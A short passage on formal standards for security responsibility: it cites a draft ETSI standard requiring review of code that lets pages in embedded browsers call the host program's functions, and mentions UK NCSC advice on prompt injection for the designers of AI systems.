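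Formal standards could set such duties in advance. ETSI's *EN 304 617 v0.0.5*, an early draft from a European standards body, would require a security review of any code that lets a page in an embedded browser call the surrounding program's functions, before that code is released. This would make the product's maker responsible for the review, though the draft does not specifically address coding agents. David C's advice on prompt injection for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was also written for the people who design AI systems.
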